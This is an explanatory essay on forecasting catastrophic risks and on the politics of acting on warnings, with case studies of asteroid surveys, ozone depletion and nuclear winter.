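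The two groups disagreed sharply about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed its forecasts much over four months of discussion, even though the organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments.

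The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. Superforecasters and specialists had both badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists gave 24.6%.

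Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median specialist 600,000. The specialists had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

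The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A formula that always predicts no change will score well until a catastrophe happens, so a good average score is poor evidence that a forecaster would predict one.

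### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so the choice of systems also matters.

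The Forecasting Research Institute reports a similar result on its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Some of the benchmark's questions come with a market price, which already reflects traders' beliefs. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on it did worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it.

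AI forecasting systems could be very useful to scanners, who could ask for probabilities on hundreds of weak signals and update them daily. But the systems' record covers only short periods. The 297 questions Metaculus scored in its spring 2026 round all resolved between January and May. An excellent score on such questions is no better evidence of an AI system's judgement about the year 2100 than of a person's.

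### From the short term to the long term

The institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones, so their record gives no reason to favor either the specialists' 6% chance of extinction or the superforecasters' 1%.

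Better questions might help, but they are hard to find. In a follow-up project, a group worried about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions answerable by 2030 that would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Most of their disagreement was about things that neither group expected to learn by 2030.

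The tournament's next large set of answers is due that year. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. The answers will show who forecasts well over eight years, which is much closer to the period scanners work with. Seventy years of the forecasts to 2100 will still be untested.

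## How a foreseen danger competes for political attention

Governments have to decide now which warnings about this century's catastrophes to act on, although nobody will know until 2100 which forecasters were right. Each warning competes for their attention with hospital waiting lists, wars and the next election. Political scientists study this competition as part of agenda-setting. Their best-known theories are based on ordinary American policy, such as health, transport and nuclear power, but they also have fairly clear implications for threats that have never occurred.

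### When governments take up an issue

John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington in the late 1970s to find out why the government took up some subjects and ignored others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three largely independent "streams". In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem, perhaps because a statistic worsens, a disaster strikes or an existing programme fails. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, most of which are dropped as impractical, too expensive or unacceptable to other specialists. The political stream consists of elections, changes of government, the public mood and the demands of organised interests. When a problem becomes pressing or the politics shifts, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. Policy is likely to change if somebody has a proposal ready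 and connects it to the problem before the window closes.

A threat that has never materialised adds little to Kingdon's problem stream, because it has caused no disaster and may not have produced a worsening statistic or a failing programme. On his account, its best chance of getting attention is a political change, such as the arrival of a minister who already cares about it. A horizon scan that delivers only a list of threats is therefore likely to achieve little by itself, because it comes with no proposal or sponsor.

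In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones sought to explain why a policy can stay the same for decades and then change abruptly. They argued that a small circle of officials, legislators and experts often controls a subject and promotes a favourable image of it. Critics make little progress until the image changes or they find a more sympathetic forum, such as a court or a different congressional committee. Attention then attracts more attention, and policy changes quickly. Civilian nuclear power, for example, had enthusiastic official support in the 1950s but had lost much of it by the end of the 1970s.

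For an unprecedented threat, this implies a long period in which evidence builds up but policy does not change, perhaps followed by a sudden and possibly excessive response. Because the theory does not predict when the change will come, both twenty years of inaction and an emergency law tomorrow would fit it, which makes it hard to test on a single threat.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He studied them as focusing events, which are sudden, visible events that draw attention to a problem. Earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention in Congress than hurricanes did, partly because earthquake scientists and engineers were organised and had proposals ready. A threat that has never happened has no focusing event of its own, so people seeking action on it need a substitute,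 such as a near miss, a smaller case or a disaster elsewhere. A comet's collision with Jupiter in 1994 and the discovery of the ozone hole both served this purpose, but some threats may have no such substitute.

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem rises and fades in an "issue-attention cycle". At first the problem may alarm specialists, but the public takes little notice. Then a dramatic event alarms the public and makes people eager to solve the problem quickly. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost, their interest declines, and another issue takes its place.

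A threat that has never happened can stay indefinitely at the start of Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle, before the public notices the problem. If the public does notice, interest should fade quickly, because there are no new victims in the news to revive it. But Downs also observed that agencies and programmes created during the enthusiastic phase often survive. A short burst of concern could therefore do lasting good if campaigners used it to set up an institution with a budget.

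The accuracy of the warning does not matter much in any of these four accounts. Events, timing and the availability of a proposal matter more, and scanners can influence only whether a proposal is available.

### The case that unprecedented threats are neglected

The American judge Richard Posner argues that the largest threats get too little attention for their severity. His book *Catastrophe* (2004) concentrates on asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. According to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, Posner attributes this neglect partly to psychological, cultural and social factors that make it hard to think clearly about such risks. Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* reports that he thinks politicians have this difficulty as well as the public.

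Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, discusses the 2005 flooding of New Orleans. Army engineers had put the annual chance of such a flood at 0.33%, or almost 10% over thirty years. An official could reasonably expect to leave office before it happened, but it was a serious risk for someone with a thirty-year mortgage.

Wiener (2016) calls the mismanagement of rare catastrophic risks the "tragedy of the uncommons". In the better-known tragedy of the commons, people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Societies can learn from such failures and agree on rules, but they cannot learn in this way from a catastrophe that has never happened. Wiener attributes the neglect of these risks to the "unavailability heuristic", "mass numbing" and "underdeterrence", among other causes.

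The unavailability heuristic follows from people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people guess that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter. The opposite is true, but words beginning with R are easier to recall. A disaster therefore feels unlikely if people can recall no examples of it. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) similarly argues that people rely on emotional memories to judge risks, and that nobody has any of human extinction.

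Mass numbing means that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a threat to a billion people may feel much like a threat to a million. Underdeterrence means that people who create a risk may have too little reason to be careful. The prospect of a lawsuit or a lost election normally discourages carelessness, but a large enough catastrophe could destroy the courts and governments that would hold them responsible.

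Wiener therefore expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, even though the public often worries more than experts about risks it has experienced. He thinks the inability to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty is, but he warns that careless precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own.

Some people inside government share this pessimism. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people with policy roles in AI or biotechnology, including civil servants and people from civil society groups and the private sector. Several thought governments would not build better systems until a disaster of some size happened. In early 2020, a United Nations policy lead said of pandemics, "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". The researchers found their interviewees through trusted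 contacts and recommendations, so the interviews don't show how common these views are.

A lack of attention to catastrophic risks does not prove that society neglects them, because a small risk deserves little attention and nobody can check most estimates of how large these risks are. Parson was persuaded that each of Posner's four risks deserved more effort, but thought Posner's general cost-benefit method was thinly developed and unevenly applied. People can also be right that society neglects catastrophes and still choose the wrong ones to worry about. Posner himself set aside natural pandemics as too small to count as true catastrophes, and superintelligent machines because they would need decades of scientific advances.

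An apparent psychological error can also be reasonable. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review of Posner's book in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses people's fear of flying after the attacks of September 2001. Past statistics made driving look much more dangerous than flying, but a sensible person could believe those statistics no longer applied.

Some unprecedented threats do receive official attention. Around 2000, a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State raised fears of a chain reaction that would convert the Earth into a small, dense sphere. Most experts thought this extremely unlikely, but teams at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, still assessed the risk. It probably helped that, unlike most catastrophic risks, this one involved a clear and imminent decision about whether one laboratory should switch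 on a machine it controlled.

### Having a solution ready

Kingdon's theory suggests a more hopeful reply. If a window is likely to open eventually, scanners can use the years of inattention to prepare a solution. In California, for example, experts called the Central Valley's flood risk a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005 because its levees were inadequate. Large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, according to *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). Supporters of Proposition 1E, a 2006 ballot measure to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control, cited Katrina in their ballot argument. The measure won 64% of the vote statewide and 67% in Los Angeles County, which would gain little directly.

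Attention can also fade before the work is finished. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the levees around New Orleans and planned to finish in 1978. The date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the levees were incomplete when Katrina struck. Local concern faded again after the storm. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and flood walls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The second question was stricter, so the figures exaggerate the fall, but the wording is unlikely to explain all of it.

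Waiting for a policy window works best for threats that come in different sizes. A flood in one state can persuade another to prepare, but after a full-scale global catastrophe there might be no government left to respond. For such threats, a prepared solution is most useful if a near miss comes first, or if the solution also protects against more common disasters. For example, a government might stockpile food for ordinary crop failures and still have it after a much larger one.

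### What a politician gains from prevention

Suppose that a programme costs 100 million a year and would avert a loss of 10 billion that has a 2% chance of happening each year. On average, it saves:

0.02 × 10 billion = 200 million a year

Suppose a programme costs 100 million a year and brings an average benefit of 200 million a year, so that the country gains 100 million a year, on average, by funding it. If voters notice the full cost in their taxes but credit the politician with only a tenth of the benefit, the politician gets credit for 20 million and blame for 100 million, a net political loss of 80 million a year. To break even, the politician would need credit for half of the benefit.

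Voters could easily give a politician little credit for the programme. Even without it, a disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year has about a 92% chance (0.98⁴) of not happening during a four-year term. In most terms, the politician will spend 400 million with no visible result, and an opponent can call the money wasted.

A country that pays to prevent a global threat also gets only part of the benefit. If a quarter of the 10 billion loss would fall on that country, the programme saves its people an average of 50 million a year, half the cost. Perfectly informed voters who cared only about their own country would reject it, although the world as a whole would gain.

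### How American voters responded to preparedness

Healy and Malhotra tested whether voters really do give less credit for prevention. They studied US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, using federal records of spending in the three years before each election. Relief spending included compensation for lost crops and money to clear debris. Preparedness spending included flood control and planning for earthquakes. In simplified form, their model was:

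V = a + b₁D + b₂R + b₃P + b₄V₀ + county effect + year effect + error

V is the percentage of a county's vote that went to the president's party, and V₀ is that party's share at the previous election. D is disaster damage, R is relief spending and P is preparedness spending, each measured as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person. The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, such as being on a flood plain, and the year effect removes national swings. The estimates therefore depend on how spending and voting changed within each county, compared with the national trend.

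The estimate for relief, b₂, was 0.454 (standard error 0.133). An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person would gain the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county. Healy and Malhotra calculate that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The estimate for preparedness, b₃, was −0.136 (standard error 0.104), statistically indistinguishable from zero. The top of its 95% confidence interval was about 0.07, less than a sixth of the estimate for relief.

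Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in total. Their standard error implies a wide range for the first figure, roughly $1.60 to $13. Both figures are also averages, and further projects might prevent less damage if the government had already done the most urgent ones. But even at the bottom of the range, preparedness would have prevented more damage than it cost. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

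The voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, and relief for shared purposes had no detectable effect on the vote. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters dislike paying in advance or simply respond to money they receive themselves. Either tendency would weaken the political incentive to prepare for global catastrophes, because most protection against them is a shared good. Short-term thinking seems a less likely explanation, since spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years.

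Prevention may earn votes when people can see it. In the late 1990s a federal scheme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to work with local businesses and leaders on preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, while the Democrats held the presidency, the change in their vote share was 1.9% higher in counties with the scheme than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because they could not rule out other differences between the counties. The Bush administration cancelled the scheme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The scheme had reportedly helped to limit the earthquake's damage.

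In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) challenge the conclusion that voters do not value prevention. They point out that Healy and Malhotra measured election results and never asked people what they wanted. In their own survey of 2,932 American adults in 2021, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% would do the reverse. Clear majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

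Gilens and colleagues then asked the same people how likely they would be to vote for an imaginary governor seeking re-election. Each person considered four versions, in which the governor had or had not increased spending on prevention or on relief. The researchers told them that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Increasing prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending did.

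Supporting an imaginary governor has no real consequences, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 referendums between 1990 and 2022 that state legislatures had put to voters solely on disaster preparedness. Voters approved nine of them, or 82%, compared with 75% of all referendums proposed by state legislatures over a similar period. The sample is small, and supporters may have waited for a favourable moment, as in California after Hurricane Katrina.

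These results are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Referendum voters see the policy named on the ballot, and the survey's respondents had it described to them, but few people read their county's flood-control budget. Survey research described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) also found that opposition came from a lack of information or misconceptions about the advantages of preparedness, rather than inexperience with disasters. Gilens and colleagues cite Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. If the problem is mainly ignorance, publicity could lead voters to credit more of prevention's benefits.

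That is less certain for a threat without precedent. In 95% of Healy and Malhotra's observations, the county had suffered at least one damaging event in the three years before the election. Gilens and colleagues asked about natural and public health disasters while COVID-19 was still spreading. When they repeated the survey in 2023, people still preferred prevention to relief. But support for spending more on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points, about twice as much as support for spending more on relief.

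### Whether policy follows public opinion

Public concern can help prevent a catastrophe only if it influences policy. Christopher Wlezien, in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), proposed that people's demand for more action, R, is the difference between the amount of policy they want, P*, and the amount they have, P:

R = P* − P

When the government spends more, demand for further spending falls, even if people want the same total as before. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence and a group of social programmes. The effect depends on people having some idea of what the government is already doing, and few know what it spends on preparing for a supervolcano. If the pattern holds, campaigners who win a new programme should expect public pressure to ease afterwards, possibly before the programme is large enough to deal with the threat.

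In *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies and found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases tested. The effect was stronger on issues that mattered more to the public. But researchers need polls, and pollsters mostly ask about prominent issues, which Burstein later argued makes estimates of the public's influence too high. The problem is worse for obscure catastrophic risks, because most people have no opinion on them for a politician to follow. A few officials and specialists may matter much more on such a risk, at least until it becomes prominent.

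### Fading concern about pandemics

COVID-19 gave officials and the public recent experience of a pandemic, so the years since have tested how long concern lasts. For its 2026 Global Risk Report, the United Nations surveyed 1,300 people from government, business, universities and other organisations in 155 countries. The perceived importance of biorisks and new pandemics fell more than that of any other risk measured. In the first survey, United Nations (2024), biorisks ranked 11th and a new pandemic 12th out of 28 risks, and at least one of them was in the top ten in three of the seven regions. By 2026, neither was in the top ten in any region, according to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026).

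Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that biorisks fell eight places in the ranking of how soon respondents expected each risk to materialise, while large-scale war rose 16. Concern about AI also rose sharply.

Downs's cycle would predict this. Under Wlezien's model, people may instead have worried less because they thought governments had dealt with the problem. But in 2024 respondents rated international institutions slightly less prepared for a new pandemic than for the average risk, so they were not satisfied then. Some of the change may also have been a sensible response to a growing danger of war.

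The rankings can make small changes look large. In 2024 the 10th risk scored 32.6 and the 15th scored 31.6. The two surveys also had different numbers of respondents from different sets of countries, and neither sampled the general public. But people in governments and international organisations help decide what to fund, so a loss of interest among them could have more direct effects than the same change in public opinion. The 2026 report cautions that some environmental risks fell in the rankings because they had become less visible, though no less dangerous, and that issues that get less attention often lose funding too.

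## Asteroids, ozone loss and nuclear winter as tests of early warning

Between 1974 and 1983, scientists warned of three global dangers that nobody had experienced: loss of the ozone layer, a large asteroid impact, and a dark, freezing "nuclear winter" after a nuclear war. Governments acted decisively on ozone and more slowly on asteroids, and historians still disagree about whether the nuclear winter warning changed policy at all. Because these cases are famous, they can't show how often warnings succeed, but the chronology of each is clear enough for researchers to ask what would probably have happened at each step without the warning.

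### Asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had struck the Earth some 65 million years ago and wiped out the dinosaurs. Their main evidence was a thin layer of clay with unusually high levels of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. Astronomers had begun the first major search for asteroids near the Earth in 1973, according to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022). The Alvarez hypothesis gave people outside astronomy a reason to care about the results.

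A much smaller asteroid could also cause a global catastrophe. Morrison (2002) told Congress in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* that one between 1 and 2 kilometres wide could throw up enough dust to cool the planet and destroy much of its food crop. He put the risk to each person at about one in a million per year, similar to that of a return flight on a commercial airline.

In 1991, a committee of the US House of Representatives called it "only prudent to assess the nature of the threat" from asteroids, and Congress asked NASA for a plan. NASA delivered the Spaceguard report, Morrison (1992), the following January. It proposed a survey that would find nearly all large asteroids in about 25 years, instead of the several centuries needed at the existing rate of discovery. According to *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, by Landis, Johnson and Fast, the plan called for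 six new telescopes costing about $50 million, plus $10–15 million a year to run them. The total over 25 years would have been roughly $300–425 million in 1990 dollars. NASA never built the network, and Morrison recalled that few people outside the House committee had supported doing anything about asteroids.

In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter. One astronomer who observed the collision with the Hubble Space Telescope told NASA that it was "a sort of punch in the gut". By Morrison's account, the House committee set a search goal in 1995. NASA opened a dedicated programme in 1998, with instructions from Congress to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 1 kilometre wide within ten years. The programme could not afford a new network, so astronomers refitted old, little-used telescopes. They reached the goal at the end of 2010, about two years late.

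The dates suggest that the comet did more than the report to get the search started. The report attracted little support for over two years, and Congress then set a goal soon after the collision. But Congress already had a plan that specified what size of asteroid to look for and how to find it. Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy had discovered the comet in 1993 during an earlier search for asteroids and comets, using a small telescope in California. Without that search, astronomers might not have been ready to observe the collision with Jupiter.

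Without the warning and the comet, astronomers would still have found more asteroids, because electronic detectors were replacing photographic plates. The Spacewatch project in Arizona had pioneered their use in the 1980s for general research on the solar system. NASA's estimate of several centuries assumed that discoveries would continue at the old rate, so it overstates the time that the warning and the comet saved. A delay of a decade or two seems more plausible.

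Astronomers have now found 878 asteroids larger than 1 kilometre, more than 96% of the estimated total, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*. None of those found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. If the missing 4% are as dangerous on average as the others seemed before they were found, this knowledge alone has cut the estimated risk from large asteroids to about one twenty-fifth of what it was before the search.

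Progress on smaller asteroids has been slower. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. The National Research Council's *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* warned that this might require new observatories, possibly including one in space. NASA missed the deadline. The task is harder because smaller asteroids are fainter and more numerous, and Congress set the deadline long before NASA had the equipment to meet it. Astronomers have found more than 11,000 of these objects, less than half of the roughly 25,000 that NASA thinks exist. As of early 2023, NASA planned to launch a space telescope for the search in 2027.

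In February 2013, an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia, shattering windows and injuring many people. NASA created a planetary defence office in January 2016. Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg (2022), in *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, link this new responsibility to growing concern about impacts and note that it followed the explosion. In September 2022, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, to test a way of deflecting asteroids. The collision shortened the orbit by about 33 minutes. This gives governments some evidence that deflection can work, although a larger asteroid would need a harder push or many more years of notice.

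The warning system had its first real test in 2025. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile had reported a new asteroid, 2024 YR4, on 27 December 2024, and by 29 January the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 was 1.3%. This was above the 1% threshold for an international warning, so the United Nations notified all its member states for the first time. Space agencies met to consider a response but decided it was too early to plan a mission. The probability peaked at 3.1% and fell to 0.004% by 24 February. Later observations put the asteroid's width at about 60 metres, enough to devastate a city but far too small to cause a global catastrophe.

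The probability rose and then fell because the observations improved, not because the astronomers had made a mistake. Early observations leave a wide band of places where an asteroid might be on the day it passes. If every place in the band is equally likely and the Earth fills 1.3% of it, the chance of a collision is 1.3%. Better observations narrow the band. While the Earth remains inside, it fills a larger share, and the probability rises, in this case to 3.1%. Once the Earth falls outside the band, the probability drops almost to zero. Without the search, 2024 YR4 would probably have gone unnoticed for longer, and governments would have had less time to act if it had been on course to hit.

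### The ozone layer

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published their warning in *Nature* in June 1974. It concerned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are so stable that they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

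Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again after the reaction, so it can repeat the process thousands of times. Ozone blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, and losing it would cause more skin cancer and damage crops. Nobody had yet observed ozone loss from CFCs, so the warning rested on laboratory chemistry and James Lovelock's discovery that the gases had already spread through the atmosphere.

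Without Molina and Rowland, someone else would probably have linked CFCs to ozone loss within a few years. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had separately worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone, although they were thinking mainly about rocket exhaust. Molina and Rowland had the advantage of identifying a large source of chlorine that governments could regulate, and Rowland campaigned publicly for a ban.

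American consumers began to abandon CFC sprays before the government required it, and in 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using the gases. The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory in 1976, and the US government banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. The warning clearly succeeded without a focusing event, since there had been no disaster and no measured loss of ozone. But the ban was also easy to adopt. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and manufacturers could switch to pumps or to hydrocarbon gases, which were often cheaper.

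Refrigerators and air conditioners had no such ready alternative, and policy on them stalled. The National Academy of Sciences also lowered its estimate of how much of the ozone layer continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy, from about 16.5% in 1979 to 2–4% by 1984. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 because it expected no regulation that would create a market for them. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs.

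Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Their colleagues had been measuring ozone there since the 1950s, long before anybody suspected CFCs, so they would have discovered the hole without the 1974 warning, but they would have had no obvious explanation for it. Molina and Rowland had identified the right chemicals, but neither they nor later modellers had predicted a deep seasonal hole over Antarctica. The models had left out reactions on icy cloud particles, which make the chlorine far more destructive.

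In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their CFC consumption by 1999. Only 30 months earlier they had refused to set any limits. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, denies in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the ozone hole explains the change. He says the negotiators worked from forecasts of gradual global loss and set the hole aside because scientists had not established its cause. The aircraft measurements that tied the hole to chlorine came out two weeks after the signing. The hole may still have influenced ministers and voters at home, who had not agreed to set it aside. Its effect on the later rules is much clearer. In 1990, after scientists had confirmed the cause, governments agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000.

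Nobody would have banned useful and apparently harmless gases without scientific evidence, but evidence wasn't enough, since governments with the same evidence made different choices. The European Community, where Britain and France had large producers, agreed in 1980 only to cut CFC use in spray cans by 30%. Public alarm, which was much stronger in the United States, explains that difference better than the evidence does.

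Cheap substitutes explain why CFCs were phased out of spray cans first, but they cannot explain the Montreal Protocol, which also covered other uses. In 1986 DuPont said that it could supply substitutes for those uses in about five years if regulation made them worth producing. The prospect of regulation therefore helped to bring about the substitutes.

DuPont's self-interest, which some people credit instead, made agreement easier once regulation seemed likely, but it did not create the pressure to regulate. The company could expect to sell more expensive replacements, and American producers wanted foreign competitors to face the same restrictions. This helps to explain why the American industry accepted international limits in 1986. But DuPont did not commit to ending CFC production until March 1988, after the evidence on the ozone hole had become much stronger.

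The protocol was also an exceptionally good bargain for the United States. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites US government estimates that it would cost the country $21 billion through 2165 and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Because the benefits were about 170 times the costs, the country could have received a small fraction of the world's benefits and still come out well ahead.

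Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year and found that it lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. This shows how serious the danger was, but it overstates what the 1974 warning achieved, because governments would hardly have ignored a growing hole for 80 years. A fairer comparison is with a world in which the hole appeared in 1985 and scientists had to work out the cause from scratch. That might have taken several more years, during which factories would have released more CFCs, which stay in the atmosphere for decades.

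### Nuclear winter

Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested in 1982 that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could block sunlight. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then calculated the effect on the climate. Their paper, often called TTAPS after their initials, appeared in *Science* in December 1983. They found that smoke could darken the sky long enough to cause freezing temperatures, even in summer. The danger was new because a country that destroyed its enemy might starve even if the enemy never struck back.

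This warning would probably have come even without TTAPS. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had also followed up Crutzen and Birks's idea. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) describes their internal study of August 1983. They calculated that smoke from a war with about 6,300 warheads could cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by at least 90% and cool the interior of continents by up to 30°C. They stressed the uncertainties but found their results in "qualitative accord" with TTAPS.

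Without Sagan, though, far fewer people would have heard about nuclear winter. He was the best-known astronomer in the United States, and he announced the findings in the magazine *Parade* about two months before the scientific paper appeared. Knoblauch (2014), in *H-Diplo Article Review*, recounts that Sagan worked with a public relations firm, toured universities and warned tens of millions of viewers in a televised discussion after the nuclear war drama *The Day After*. The campaign also made it easier to dismiss the science as politics. Edward Teller, a founder of the Livermore laboratory and a supporter of Ronald Reagan's missile defence plan, called Sagan a "propagandizer".

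Later models produced less extreme cooling, which some scientists called "nuclear autumn". Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, says the large studies of the 1980s still supported the main conclusion that a full-scale war would cause catastrophic cooling. He argues that scientists' views have tended to vary with their employer, with university scientists finding severe effects and weapons laboratories emphasising doubt. The incentives he describes are real, but Livermore's 1983 results show that working for a weapons laboratory did not determine what scientists found, and even Teller wrote that nuclear winter "has not been excluded".

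#### Reagan and Gorbachev

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both knew about nuclear winter. Retro Report shows Reagan mentioning it in a February 1985 interview, in which he said that many reputable scientists believed a nuclear war would have no winner. The National Security Archive (2022) records that he called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, Gorbachev told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on him. The physicist Frank von Hippel, who worked with Soviet scientists on arms control, told Retro Report that Gorbachev had said the theory had influenced his concern about nuclear war. In January 1986, less than a year after taking office, Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century.

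Such statements show that the leaders were thinking about nuclear winter, but not that they would have acted differently without it. Both already knew that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly. Reagan wrote in his diary on 10 October 1983, about three weeks before Sagan's article, that *The Day After* had left him "greatly depressed". Gorbachev's later praise for Sagan is weaker evidence than a record of his reasons from 1985 would be. American intelligence officials had no such record for his predecessors, and The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984* reproduces their admission that they did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed.

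The American government's plans changed little. A 1985 report, described in the Los Angeles Times article *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, found that military planners did not consider how much smoke and dust an attack on a particular target would create. The national civil defence agency had not studied the long-term effects. In *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, Rueter and Kalil found that supporters of a stronger military and their opponents both used the theory to defend what they already believed. The supporters wanted new weapons that would start fewer fires, and the opponents wanted arms control.

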